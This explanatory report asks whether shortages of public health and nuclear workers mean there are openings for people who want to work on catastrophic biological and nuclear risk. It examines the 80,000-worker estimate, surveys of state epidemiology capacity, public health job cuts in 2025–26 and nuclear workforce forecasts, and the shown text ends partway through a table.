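# Broad workforce shortages and shortages of people working on biological and nuclear catastrophe

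## What a shortage is, and which work counts as catastrophic-risk work

Biological catastrophe, nuclear catastrophe and advanced artificial intelligence are among the main dangers that researchers on global catastrophic risk study. A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilisation worldwide, and the usual example is an engineered pandemic. The main nuclear fear is a war that kills tens of millions of people directly and perhaps billions more through crop failure. Each danger is related to the work of a large, long-established sector. Health departments, hospitals and laboratories deal with disease in general, while power companies, weapons laboratories and cleanup contractors deal with nuclear technology. Both sectors regularly report shortages of workers. Far fewer people work mainly on the worst cases, and their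 labour market does not necessarily follow that of the wider sector.

The difference matters to anyone choosing a first job or changing career. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, attracts many junior applicants for few junior posts. Public health and the nuclear industry publish large shortage figures, such as the estimate that US state and local health departments need 80,000 more full-time-equivalent staff. These facts don't by themselves show that a newcomer who wants to reduce catastrophic risk should go into biology or the nuclear field.

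This reasoning may apply the word "shortage" to two different groups of workers. The premise concerns a lack of nurses, disease investigators, welders and reactor operators, but the conclusion follows only if specialists in engineered pathogens or arms control are lacking. A health department can be desperate for nurses while a biosecurity institute turns away good candidates. A shortage figure may also include posts that somebody thinks necessary but no employer can pay for, though a job seeker will naturally read it as a count of open jobs. Biology or nuclear policy may still be the right choice for a particular person, but the figures cannot support that advice until it is clear which workers are missing and whether the figures count open jobs or unfunded posts.

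### Four meanings of a shortage

Economists began to distinguish between meanings of "shortage" in the 1950s, when American employers and officials were warning that the country lacked engineers and scientists. *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) tested the warning against earnings records and distinguished three uses of the term. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999), a review from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, sets them out. In the first, a profession is short of workers when its numbers fall below a social goal, such as enough teachers for a chosen class size. In the second, employers demand more labour at the prevailing wage than workers supply. In the third, which Blank and Stigler preferred, the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number demanded at the salaries of the recent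 past, so salaries rise.

Staffing models and workforce targets still use the social-goal sense of shortage. They measure a *needs gap*, which is the difference between current staff and the number judged necessary for a task, whether or not anyone will pay to employ that many. A *vacancy* is a funded post that an employer is trying to fill.

An *economic shortage* exists when employers want to hire more workers at the going wage than are willing to take the jobs. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, add that the imbalance must be sustained and is specific to a place and time. On a standard supply and demand diagram, the shortage is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a wage below the one where they cross. The definition includes only jobs that employers have the money to fill. According to Veneri, Walter Franke and Irvin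 Sobel, who studied six skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St Louis in the 1960s, counted a shortage only where employers had "budgeted funds" for the positions.

A *funding constraint* is nearly the reverse of an economic shortage. Suitable people are available, and there is no money to employ them.

A hypothetical example shows how far the four can differ. A state health department's outbreak unit has 25 epidemiologists, but a staffing model based on the state's population estimates that it needs 40. The legislature funds 28 posts, so the unit is advertising three. Two are general posts that opened last month and have already drawn eight qualified applicants, all willing to start at the advertised salary. The third, for a specialist in pathogen genomics, has been open for fourteen months because people who can do the work earn more in industry.

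| Measure | Number | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs gap | 15 | More funded posts and people to fill them, or a less demanding staffing model |
| Vacancies | 3 | Ordinary hiring for two, better pay or more specialists for one |
| Economic shortage | 1 | Better pay in genomics, or more people trained in it |
| Funding constraint | 6 | Money to hire the general applicants left over |

All four numbers are correct. A newspaper could truthfully report that the state lacks 15 epidemiologists, but a new graduate in general epidemiology who applied because of that report would be competing with eight other people for two jobs. The unit needs twelve posts it has no budget for, and it could fill half of them at once from the applicants it is about to reject. A student willing to take the time to train in genomics would face a very different job market at the same employer.

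The meanings also differ in whether the shortage corrects itself. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) lists five situations in which people say that a country produces too few scientists: output has fallen, foreign competitors are gaining, the producers wish to produce more, the nation needs more than it has, or the market demands more than it gets. Only unmet market demand corrects itself. Employers raise their offers, unemployment in the field falls, students notice, and some years later more of them graduate. An unmet national need has no such effect until somebody turns it into paid jobs or cheaper training. The legislature in the example could leave those twelve posts unfunded for decades without students learning that the work is worth preparing for.

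### How to tell an economic shortage from a stated need

Economists judge shortages by what employers do, because employers can say they need workers without spending anything. Opening a post commits money, and raising the salary commits more. Barnow and colleagues consider a rise in the number and duration of vacancies the best indication of a shortage. Duration matters because every labour market has some vacancies. Workers leave, and replacing them takes a few weeks or months. There is no agreed point at which a slow search becomes a shortage, but a rise in both the number and duration of vacancies is hard to explain by ordinary turnover.

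Pay is the other main test. Employers who cannot find people should outbid one another, so wages in the occupation should rise relative to those in jobs with similar requirements. They may first try cheaper remedies, such as wider advertising, overtime, signing bonuses, lower entry requirements, or training for less qualified recruits. If an employer complains of a shortage but does none of these things, the complaint may be about something else. Veneri describes employers who get used to a certain calibre of applicant when labour is plentiful. When the market tightens, they have to settle for candidates below their ideal, and they see this as a shortage even though they have filled the job with a qualified worker.

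Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained why wages do not immediately rise to the level that ends a shortage. In what they called a "dynamic shortage", demand keeps growing faster than supply can follow. According to Veneri, they attributed this to a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply of workers that responds little to pay, and slow reactions. A firm needs time to notice that it cannot hire at the current salary and to decide on a higher one, and workers need time to learn of better offers and act on them.

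Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had already worked out the mathematics for many connected occupations. The case of a single occupation is enough to show the mechanism. Let *X* be the shortage, meaning demand minus supply, and let *p* be the wage. Employers raise the wage in proportion to the shortage, so that d*p*/d*t* = *kX*, where *k* measures how quickly they react. Demand grows by *e* posts a year. Each unit of extra pay closes the gap by *m* posts, partly by attracting workers and partly by discouraging hiring. The shortage then changes at the rate

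d*X*/d*t* = *e* − *mkX*.

If the market starts in balance, the shortage grows towards *e*/(*mk*) and stays near that level for as long as demand keeps growing. The wage rises at a rate that approaches *e*/*m* a year, but it stays below the wage that would clear the market. Suppose demand grows by ten posts a year, an extra $1,000 of salary closes the gap by two posts, and employers raise salaries by $500 a year for each post they cannot fill. The market settles at ten unfilled posts, with pay rising by $5,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, there are only five unfilled posts, but pay still rises by $5,000 a year. If demand stops growing, the shortage gradually disappears. In this model, a lasting shortage therefore produces both persistent vacancies and rising wages.

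Whether engineers were scarce in the 1950s is harder to settle than either account might suggest. Arrow thought that rising demand and slow adjustment explained part of the shortage that observers reported after the war. But since 1939, engineers' pay had fallen relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers and even manufacturing workers, according to the summary of Blank and Stigler's findings in Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?* quotes Arrow and Capron's own remark that "It is remarkable how little direct evidence is available."

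Butz and colleagues applied similar tests to American PhD scientists forty years later. They found no sign of the earnings premium that a shortage should produce. Unemployment among chemists and recent PhD graduates in mathematics and biomedicine had risen or levelled off in the 1990s while the national rate fell. The pattern looked more like a surplus, though the data were patchy and the earnings figures did not separate scientists from other PhDs.

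These signs can mislead in both directions. Veneri screened 68 US occupations for the years 1992 to 1997, looking for employment growth at least 50 per cent faster than average, wage growth at least 30 per cent faster, and unemployment at least 30 per cent lower. Seven occupations passed. Other evidence confirmed a shortage of special education teachers, but Veneri found no reports of shortages in the other six occupations, which included dental hygienists and airline pilots. Computer systems analysts failed the screen while employers were complaining of a shortage. Their numbers grew by 77 per cent, but their pay rose by 13.3 per cent, compared with 13.0 per cent for all workers. Veneri concluded that neither general statistics nor anecdotes are enough alone, and that each occupation needs its own investigation.

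The wage test is less reliable where a legislature or pay scale fixes salaries, as is often the case in public health and government nuclear work, because employers may be unable to raise pay to compete for workers. School systems that pay every teacher on the same scale, for instance, cannot match what private firms offer mathematics graduates. Flat pay in a health department or federal agency is therefore weak evidence against a shortage, and long vacancies deserve more weight there.

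Official statistics can miss shortages in small specialities. Barnow and colleagues point out that US occupational statistics put all computer programmers in one class, although employers look for people with particular skills. Similarly, a class called "epidemiologists" does not separate out the few who work on engineered pandemics. Because official wage and employment series cannot show whether those few are scarce, the evidence has to come from headcounts, job postings and the experience of people who hire.

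### Sorting the biological jobs

The size of a workforce depends on how it is defined. Blank and Stigler (1957) observed in *A General View of the Technological Professions* that the professional societies and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of American engineers in 1950 at about 400,000, while the census reported 540,000. The census used a looser definition of an engineer. They thought either definition would do if it was used consistently. Catastrophic-risk-focused work is work whose main purpose is to prevent or limit worst-case biological or nuclear events, and counts of the people doing it and of vacancies should use the same definition. The broad workforce is everyone in the larger occupation or sector, whatever risk they work on.

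In biology, the broadest group is general public health. Its staff run vaccination clinics, inspect food and water, trace infections and try to reduce chronic illness. Pandemic preparedness is narrower and includes outbreak surveillance, vaccine development, emergency planning and medical stockpiles, mostly for natural outbreaks such as influenza or COVID-19.

GCBR work starts from the worst case, which may be a pathogen designed to get past ordinary defences. Some specialists screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop buyers from assembling dangerous viruses. Others sequence all the genetic material in wastewater or nasal swabs, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone shows symptoms. Others plan stocks of reusable respirators for essential workers. More recently, specialists have begun working to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image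 molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Few people in the wider biosecurity field work specifically on catastrophic risks, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its companion guide, *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, contrasts the many thousands of people who work on pandemics in general with the relative neglect of extreme risks. Both are judgements rather than headcounts, and they come from an organisation that wants more people in the field. The occupations also differ. Work on protective equipment mostly calls for engineers and managers, 80,000 Hours notes, so even a severe shortage of epidemiologists would be weak evidence about the demand for people who design and stockpile respirators.

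The border between preparedness and GCBR work is open to dispute because the same laboratory can serve both. Surveillance that detects a small outbreak may also detect a large one, and a vaccine effective against a whole family of viruses helps whether the next virus in that family comes from an animal or a laboratory. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the pandemic guide, has estimated that most of the spending that usefully reduces GCBRs goes to work without that explicit aim. Counting work by its useful effects therefore gives a much larger field than counting it by its stated purpose. The main-purpose test leaves out much valuable work, but it identifies the jobs that someone who wants to specialise in worst-case risks would apply for.

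### Sorting the nuclear jobs

The word "nuclear" covers jobs that have even less in common. Power generation employs the people who build, run and regulate reactors that produce electricity. Weapons production involves designing, making and maintaining warheads. Waste cleanup protects workers, neighbours and groundwater from the radioactive material that reactors and old weapons plants leave behind. Nuclear security protects nuclear materials, weapons and facilities from theft, sabotage and attack. Nuclear-risk reduction is policy, research and advocacy meant to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive. It includes arms control talks, studies of how a crisis might escalate, safeguards against false alarms, and limits on a president's sole authority to launch.

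Nuclear-risk reduction meets the main-purpose test most clearly. Few people influence the key decisions. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* refers to "several hundred people" who contribute to decisions that affect the risk of nuclear war, a rough figure that leaves out many researchers and campaigners. Nuclear power generation and waste cleanup don't meet the test on any ordinary reading, however serious a local accident might be.

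People disagree about the cases in between. A stolen nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but whether that counts as a worst-case event depends on how much worse you think a full nuclear exchange would be. Work to prevent proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, overlaps with both security and risk reduction. 80,000 Hours guesses that it matters less than preventing launches and arms build-ups among states that already have nuclear weapons.

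People disagree most about whether weapons production counts as catastrophic-risk work. Supporters of deterrence can argue that a reliable arsenal prevents nuclear war, while advocates of disarmament can argue that the arsenal is the danger. 80,000 Hours lists resilient deterrence without a new arms race among its goals. Keeping weapons production in its own category avoids settling this disagreement by definition.

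An employer's name also does not show whether a job counts as catastrophic-risk work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, manages the country's warheads and also works on safety and nonproliferation. 80,000 Hours has the impression that the agency sometimes finds it hard to hire, but does not say whether the unfilled jobs are for machinists or for experts in treaty verification. At the national laboratories, most staff design and maintain warheads, while a few positions influence policy. Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger worked at the Pentagon, which would have fought a nuclear war. In 1981, as young officials there, they found that the actual war plans called for far more destruction than the official guidance did, and they rewrote the top-level guidance. Seven years later, Miller concluded from another review that the United States could halve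 the number of strategic weapons it thought it needed.

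## Staffing estimates and the job market in public health and epidemiology

The figure of 80,000 missing public health workers comes from Staffing Up, a 2020–2021 project by the Public Health Accreditation Board and the de Beaumont Foundation. US state and local health departments had lost 15 per cent of their workforce since 2008. Their leaders had no agreed standard for how many staff a community needs, whereas officials who plan medical care can cite doctor-to-population ratios when they ask for money. The project aimed to give public health officials a national number that would help them win funding.

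### How researchers arrived at 80,000

*Protecting the Public's Health* (2021), from the Public Health Accreditation Board, bases its estimate of extra staff on the Foundational Public Health Services, which the field drew up in 2013 and 2014 as a minimum package for every health department. The package covers programmes such as communicable disease control and environmental health, along with the organisational functions that support them. Many departments do much more than this. State and local departments employed about 200,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but the paper estimates that only about 104,000 of them worked on the basic package.

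The researchers next needed to find out what the full package would cost. Four states (Colorado, Ohio, Oregon and Washington) had already asked their health departments this, which provided a sample of 168 local departments. Departments in Colorado, Oregon and Washington used zero-based budgeting, which means they priced each service from scratch rather than starting from their existing budgets. Ohio's departments estimated how fully they already delivered each service, and the researchers calculated the extra hours of labour needed to deliver it in full. If staffing rose in proportion to delivery, a department that delivered half of a service with two workers would need two more. The researchers adjusted the costs for inflation and local prices, and converted spending on contractors into an equivalent number of staff.

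They then modelled staffing as a function of population alone, which gave better predictions than adding other characteristics, such as how rural an area was and how much need it had. They applied the model to all 2,450 local departments in the country and estimated that 53,402 more FTEs were needed, on top of the 72,817 already providing the basic services. Small departments had the largest gaps in proportion to their size. Those serving fewer than 25,000 people would together have to grow from about 4,000 staff to 13,000, while those serving more than half a million would have to grow by about half.

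The state estimate is less well supported than the local one. Only three state departments had supplied cost data, too few to repeat the method used for local departments, so the researchers assumed that states and localities would keep their current division of work. In environmental health, for instance, 78 per cent of staff worked in local departments and 22 per cent in state ones. If the local model called for 780 more environmental health workers, the state total would rise by 220. Repeating this calculation for each service gave 26,030 extra state posts. Any error in the local estimate also affects the state estimate.

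The two figures add up to 79,432, which the project rounded to 80,000, with about 54,000 posts in local departments and 26,000 in state ones. This is the number of people that departments would need in an ordinary year, so it leaves out surge staff, the extra people a department takes on in an emergency such as a pandemic. It also leaves out tribal and territorial health departments.

The estimate could be too high or too low. All four states have decentralised systems, in which local departments run many services themselves, and only 11 of the sampled departments served more than 500,000 people. The departments also costed their own needs and had little reason to underestimate them. On the other hand, services outside the basic package take up about a third of local staff in Ohio, and the model does not cover any shortages in those services. Thirteen of the 28 members of the project's steering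 committee answered a survey about the estimate. Most found it reasonable and some thought it too small, but many were reluctant to support it until they had seen more of the method.

The researchers did not count job advertisements, applicants or unfilled posts, or look at pay. The 80,000 posts are therefore an estimate of unmet need, not of how many posts departments could afford to open. The estimate also combines epidemiologists, nurses, inspectors and office staff. One official interviewed for the project recalled a calculator from the pandemic that gave a requirement of about 100,000 contact tracers. The official's agency ignored the number because it could never have paid for them.

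### A growing workforce and a growing gap

Epidemiologists' work is more relevant to pandemics than that of most health department staff, and there are better data on them. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), their professional association, has surveyed state health departments every few years since 2001. Each state's chief epidemiologist counts the people who do epidemiology, whatever their job titles, and estimates how many more the department would need to reach full capacity. Every state has responded since 2004.

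| Year | Epidemiologists in post | More needed | Share of the ideal number in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 3,300 | about 1,200 | 74% |
| 2021 | 4,135 | 2,196 | 65% |
| 2024 | 5,706 | 2,537 | 69% |

The figures for 2017 are derived from *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*, which put the need at nearly 1,200 more epidemiologists, a 36 per cent increase. The later figures come from CSTE (2026), the full report on its 2024 survey, and cover only state departments. JPHMP Direct's *Further Insight from CSTE's 2021 Epidemiology Capacity Assessment (ECA)* puts the need at 8,000 when local, tribal and territorial agencies are included.

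Between 2021 and 2024, the states added 1,571 epidemiologists, but the number they said they lacked rose by 341. The gap grew because the estimate of how many they would ideally have rose by even more than the workforce did, from 6,331 to 8,243. The gap shrank slightly as a proportion of the workforce.

Part of the rise comes from new kinds of work. In 2021 the states had five epidemiologists in genomics, who use the genetic sequences of pathogens to trace outbreaks. By 2024 they had 39 and wanted another 80. The number working in informatics, on the systems that collect and exchange health data, grew from 198 to 685, and the stated need grew from 166 to 249. Wastewater surveillance and tribal epidemiology first appeared as separate categories in 2024 and account for 75 of the missing posts, though some of that need may have been counted in other categories before.

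The end of the COVID-19 emergency explains less of the change in staffing estimates than one might expect. In 2021 the chief epidemiologists wanted 562 more people for infectious disease and 454 more for the COVID-19 response. Three years later they wanted 1,019 more for infectious disease and 38 more for COVID-19. The combined need barely changed, from 1,016 to 1,057, although the number of people working in the two areas rose from 2,476 to 3,051. The total number the states considered full staffing therefore rose by slightly more than the number of epidemiologists they gained.

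Some of the change may come from the survey itself. Half of the chief epidemiologists had held their jobs for less than five years, so many of the 2024 respondents had not answered in 2021, and CSTE acknowledges that deciding who counts as an epidemiologist is partly subjective. The 2024 questionnaire also split infectious disease into ten programmes, such as tuberculosis and hepatitis, and respondents may well find more gaps when they consider each programme separately than when they give a single figure for all ten. Respondents also did not have to keep their estimates within a budget. Ninety per cent of states rated their capacity to investigate health problems as substantial or better, but "substantial" starts at 50 per cent of what is adequate, so states with that rating could still ask for many more epidemiologists.

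States had far fewer vacancies than the number of additional epidemiologists they said they needed. In 2017 they had 353 vacant epidemiology posts and were actively recruiting for 314 of them. In 2024 they had 939 and intended to fill 685. CSTE counts a post as vacant if there is work for it and the job could start within 30 days, whether or not the department has the money for it, so the posts that human resources staff were working to fill are the better guide to real openings. These came to 26 per cent of the stated need in 2017 and 27 per cent in 2024.

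Filling all 939 vacancies would increase the number of people in post, currently 5,706, by 16 per cent. CSTE's recommendations wrongly give the increase as 37 per cent, which is the share of the additional need that the vacancies would meet.

After inflation, state salaries for epidemiologists fell between 2021 and 2024 at every level except the middle one, where they rose by less than 2 per cent. Economists look for rising pay as a sign of a shortage, but its absence is only weak evidence against one when salaries follow civil service pay scales. The pay trend also helps to explain why health departments lose experienced people. The typical salary range for a mid-level state epidemiologist goes up to $99,000, while the median in scientific research and development, often at drug companies, is $126,000.

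### Which epidemiologists are missing

The 2024 survey divides the gap by programme, which makes it possible to see how much of it concerns epidemics at all.

| Programme area | More needed | Share of the gap | Posts states meant to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease (ten programmes) | 1,019 | 40% | 220 |
| Informatics | 249 | 10% | 113 |
| Chronic disease | 160 | 6% | 41 |
| Maternal and child health | 145 | 6% | 69 |
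| Environmental health | 143 | 6% | 36 |
| Generalists | 131 | 5% | 32 |
| Genomics | 80 | 3% | 8 |
| Preparedness and disaster epidemiology | 58 | 2% | 34 |
| Wastewater surveillance | 54 | 2% | 5 |
| COVID-19 response | 38 | 1% | 20 |
| Oral health | 31 | 1% | 4 |
| All other areas | 430 | 17% | 106 |

Rounding makes the columns differ slightly from CSTE's totals. The "other" row includes injuries, birth and death records, substance use, occupational health and mental health.

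Infectious disease is by far the largest item, but most of it has little to do with pandemics. Sexually transmitted diseases, HIV, viral hepatitis and tuberculosis account for 364 of the 1,019 missing posts. Another 164 are for infections caught in hospitals and drug-resistant germs. Respiratory disease programmes need 75 more people, and programmes for diseases carried by insects and animals need 72.

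Emergency preparedness, the category closest in name to catastrophic risk, accounts for 58 posts, or 2.3 per cent of the gap. That is about one person per state, and the category also covers hurricanes and other disasters. The gap in chronic disease is almost three times as large.

A more generous count would add genomics, wastewater surveillance, respiratory disease and COVID-19 to preparedness, since all of these would help to detect or track a new pandemic. Together they come to 305 posts, or 12 per cent of the gap, and states were trying to fill about 110 of them. Adding general infectious disease and the diseases carried by insects and animals raises the share to 21 per cent. The survey has no category for engineered pathogens. People in these posts spend most of their time on illnesses such as influenza, measles and food poisoning, so these jobs are part of the broad workforce.

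Percentages can also mislead when the numbers are small. State health departments say they need four times as many mental health epidemiologists as they have, the largest proportional increase of any area. That means adding 60 to the current 19, and in early 2024 the departments planned to fill four positions.

Informatics looks most like an economic shortage. States had 120 informatics vacancies and were recruiting for 113 posts, a much higher proportion than in most programmes. About six in ten told CSTE that being unable to hire people with the necessary skills was among their biggest challenges in modernising data systems. Health departments compete for these people with employers in other industries. Even in informatics, though, uncertain long-term funding was a more common concern, named by about nine in ten.

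Outbreak forecasters build models of how a disease will spread, which would matter a great deal in a severe pandemic. Forty-five state and territorial epidemiologists agreed that forecasts would be useful to decision makers in the next emergency, but states and territories together employed only 29 full-time-equivalent forecasters, and 79 per cent of health departments had none. Of the 46 departments that explained why, 28 cited cost, 24 said they had put other data work first, and 23 said it was difficult to recruit someone with the right training. Some of these departments might have welcomed a trained forecaster, but others would have had no post to offer.

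### The job market of 2025 and 2026

The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) finished collecting survey responses in April 2024, which now looks like a high point for hiring. Federal money, much of it from temporary pandemic funds, paid for 84 per cent of state epidemiology staff. State departments expected to lose about 1,020 epidemiologists, or 18 per cent of the total, when those funds ran out. The Big Cities Health Coalition (2024), which represents large urban health departments, expected its members to lose another 440, or 24 per cent of theirs.

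Staffing at local health departments rose by 20 per cent between 2019 and 2022, but most of the increase came from contract and seasonal workers, according to the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO). By 2023, a later NACCHO survey found, 19 per cent of local departments were losing staff through layoffs or attrition, up from 14 per cent in 2021. Among large departments, the share was nearly 40 per cent.

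On 24 March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled nearly $12 billion in grants to state and local agencies, according to The Nation's Health. Congress had meant the money for pandemic preparedness, infrastructure, mental health and other programmes. Healthbeat's *5 From the Field* (2025) puts the sum at $11.4 billion and says the decision led to a court dispute. Mississippi lost $230 million. Its state health officer, Daniel Edney, said in an interview for Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026) that the state's health department had been using the money to prepare for the next pandemic and rebuild what the last one had worn down, and he compared the result to a house abandoned halfway through construction.

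The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had 26.7 per cent fewer staff in February 2026 than in September 2024, and the Food and Drug Administration had 21.6 per cent fewer, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. The number of federal public health programme specialists, who advise grant recipients and check whether programmes work, fell by a third.

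New hiring has replaced only a small part of these losses. An analysis by the union that represents CDC employees, reported in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026), found that the agency posted 147 job announcements between January and early September 2026. It made 95 hires between January and July, about one for every six people it had laid off or placed on leave. The union has an interest in the dispute, but it used the government's own recruitment and personnel data. HHS replied that the CDC was hiring strategically and still meeting its critical responsibilities.

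Graduates felt the effects almost immediately. Columbia University's school of public health usually draws 50 to 90 employers to its spring career fair, but in 2025 about a quarter of them stayed away, including every federal agency. Heather Krasna, who studies the public health workforce at Columbia, told Think Global Health that the class of 2025 had entered one of the worst public health job markets Krasna had seen. J.P. Leider of the University of Minnesota knew of students who had been job hunting for eight months or more. Some were competing with people with years of experience at the CDC or at the US Agency for International Development, which the government had dissolved.

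Some of those experienced competitors were University of North Carolina graduates who went back to the university's career office for help after losing their jobs. Before the cuts, one adviser there held about three-quarters of appointments with students and the rest with alumni. For several months afterwards, about three-quarters were with alumni, according to Carolina Public Health's *Gillings Career Services Cares for Students and Alumni Amid Federal Funding Cuts*.

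*Public Health Job Market 2026* (Jordan, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of Emory University's 511 graduates in 2024 had found a job or gone on to further study. This is the best recent placement figure from a single school, but it describes the market before the cuts, and Emory was still collecting data on the class of 2025 in the spring of 2026. Of the 2024 graduates who found work, 24 per cent went into academia and 23 per cent into government. Both sectors have since shrunk. Universities lost thousands of public health jobs in 2025, according to a report by the schools' own association, described in The EDU Ledger's *Federal Funding Cuts Devastate Academic Public Health Programs*. By the spring, Jordan could find only 35 openings listed for all of HHS in 2026, and noted that state and local departments were offering more.

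Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Think Global Health cites official statistics showing that the number of epidemiologists employed in the United States rose from 7,500 in May 2020 to 11,460 in 2025. Krasna still describes the market for their skills as robust once hospitals, insurers and drug companies are included. Some state and local agencies have expanded to make up for lost federal support. Diane Lauderdale of the University of Chicago says that graduates are finding jobs that use their training, though they have become less selective. Health care, the main alternative to government, may not have jobs for everyone, since Axios (2026) reported in January that hiring there was levelling off.

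Most of this evidence comes from well-known schools that need to attract students, so it probably errs on the optimistic side. Their career staff's descriptions of a very hard market therefore deserve some weight. The schools also steer graduates away from the jobs covered by the staffing estimates. A graduate who takes a post in hospital administration or workplace wellness does not fill any of the 80,000 positions.

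### Why a large gap and too few jobs exist together

Emory's 2024 graduates earned an average of $69,000. At that salary, 80,000 new workers would cost about $5.5 billion a year before benefits, offices or equipment. The funding would have to continue each year, because people cannot build careers on a grant that ends after two years, but departments that depend on temporary federal money cannot guarantee it. Emergency funding had let states hire staff they later doubted they could keep. In the 2024 survey, one state epidemiologist reported being unable to hire at all because of the budget outlook.

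Budget cuts both widen the needs gap and make jobs scarcer. If states had lost all 1,020 epidemiologists they expected to lose, and the ideal number had stayed at 8,243, the gap would have grown by 40 per cent, from 2,537 to 3,557. Those 1,020 experienced people would have been looking for work, when states were recruiting for only 685 posts even before the cuts. The actual losses may have been smaller, since departments moved some pandemic staff into permanent roles.

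New graduates are at a disadvantage in such a market. State epidemiologists told CSTE that recruits with a fresh master's degree often needed a lot of on-the-job training, and that skilled candidates could earn more elsewhere. A department with funding for one post would choose a former CDC investigator over a new graduate.

The union at the CDC counts about 50 programmes that Congress has funded but that have few staff to run them. The Office on Smoking and Health, for example, has a budget of $246 million, but its full-time employees are on paid leave and are not allowed to work. Training more graduates would not help these programmes, because funding and trained people are already available and the obstacle is a political decision about whom the agency may employ.

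The number of people with public health degrees was never the main limit on staffing. American universities awarded about 18,000 master's degrees in public health in 2020, 21,500 in 2023 and around 20,000 in 2024, according to figures Leider compiled for Think Global Health. Not all of these graduates are epidemiologists, but a single year's class is about eight times the gap that state epidemiologists reported. CSTE notes that the number of public health students grew over recent decades, but the number employed by government agencies did not grow to match.

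Students respond to the prospects they see. The Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health (ASPPH) reports that applications for the Master of Public Health jumped when COVID-19 arrived and then fell. Enrolment in these programmes dropped by 15 per cent in the 2024–25 academic year, before the federal cuts, while enrolment in the professional doctorate rose by 14 per cent. The cuts may reduce master's enrolment further, and so may new limits on federal student loans. From July 2026 a new law caps these loans at $20,500 a year for graduate students, and a related rule denies public health students the higher limits available to students in some other professions. ASPPH (2026) has joined a lawsuit against the rule.

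If enrolment keeps falling and funding later recovers, health departments could have money for posts but too few applicants. That would be an economic shortage, which the present figures do not show. For now, funding looks more likely to shrink. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* lists state and local preparedness among the programmes facing substantial proposed cuts, and warns that attrition and hiring limits would keep weakening health departments even if Congress rejected the deepest cuts.

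## Workforce projections and staffing audits in nuclear energy, weapons and security

Forecasts of nuclear power jobs depend heavily on how many new reactors the forecaster expects companies to build, whereas the estimate of 80,000 missing public health workers was based on services that people already need. For weapons and waste cleanup, government auditors compare an agency's staff with the number the agency once said it needed. These forecasts and audits give figures ranging from a few hundred people to several hundred thousand, and the largest figures have the least to do with nuclear war or terrorism.

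### Job forecasts and the reactors they assume

A forecaster assumes how much reactor capacity will open and when, then adds up the people needed to build and run each project. Suppose 3,000 people take five years to build a reactor, which then employs 500 permanent staff. If companies start one reactor a year, 15,000 builders will be working from the fifth year onwards, and the permanent staff will grow by 500 a year after that. If the orders stop, the construction jobs will disappear within five years, but the permanent ones will remain.

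The US Department of Energy has estimated that the country would need 375,000 workers to add 200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, or about 1,900 per gigawatt. Existing reactors supply about 100 gigawatts, and nuclear power generation employs about 57,900 people, or 580 per gigawatt. At that rate, running the new plants would take about 116,000 people. Most of the other 260,000 or so would presumably build plants or make parts for them.

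Vinoski and Hiatt (2026) arrive at a far smaller number in *The Nuclear Workforce*, written for the National Center for Energy Analytics and based on a study the center commissioned from the University of Southern California. In the middle scenario of three, direct employment rises by about 13,100 jobs, from about 52,900 in 2025 to just over 66,000 in 2031, then falls to about 60,800 in 2035 as construction ends.

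The department's figure is almost thirty times as large, but both forecasts imply roughly the same amount of labour per gigawatt. In the middle scenario, nuclear generation grows by only 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, about what 5 to 10 gigawatts of new capacity would supply. The peak therefore implies 1,300 to 2,600 extra workers per gigawatt, a range that includes the department's 1,900. The comparison is rough because the smaller forecast includes restarts of closed plants as well as new ones, but nearly all of the difference comes from the number of reactors in each forecast.

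Even five-year projections vary widely. In the low scenario, companies restart only Palisades and Three Mile Island, large new reactors are delayed, and employment peaks at 57,000 to 60,000. If every planned restart goes ahead and construction speeds up, the peak is 80,000 to 85,000. The starting point is also uncertain, since Vinoski and Hiatt give 52,900 jobs for 2025 but also measure growth from the department's 2024 count of 57,900. Measured from the higher count, employment grows by 14 per cent instead of 25 in the middle scenario and hardly at all in the low one.

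The study drew its data from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, and from companies' financial reports and news releases. Companies have reasons to announce reactors early, so the projects it counts are more likely to open late than ahead of schedule. President Trump's 2025 target of 400 gigawatts by 2050 is even more ambitious and would require adding about 300 gigawatts. Vinoski and Hiatt concede that the country may not have enough workers to meet the target and would then have to accept a longer timeline. In that case, a shortage of one kind of worker would delay projects that would have employed others, so some of the projected jobs would never exist.

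### Trades, operators and engineers

Vinoski and Hiatt also project the number of workers in each occupation in 2030, assuming something close to the Trump administration's plans. Their ranges add up to between 64,700 and 78,700 people, which is mostly above the middle scenario.

| Occupation | 2025 | 2030 | Increase between midpoints | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled trades | 8,200–9,100 | 16,000–21,500 | 10,100 | 51% |
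| Project managers, radiation safety, IT, administration and other support | 17,500–20,000 | 20,500–24,500 | 3,750 | 19% |
| Engineers | 6,900–7,400 | 9,200–10,400 | 2,650 | 13% |
| Operators and technicians | 11,500–13,200 | 13,400–15,800 | 2,250 | 11% |
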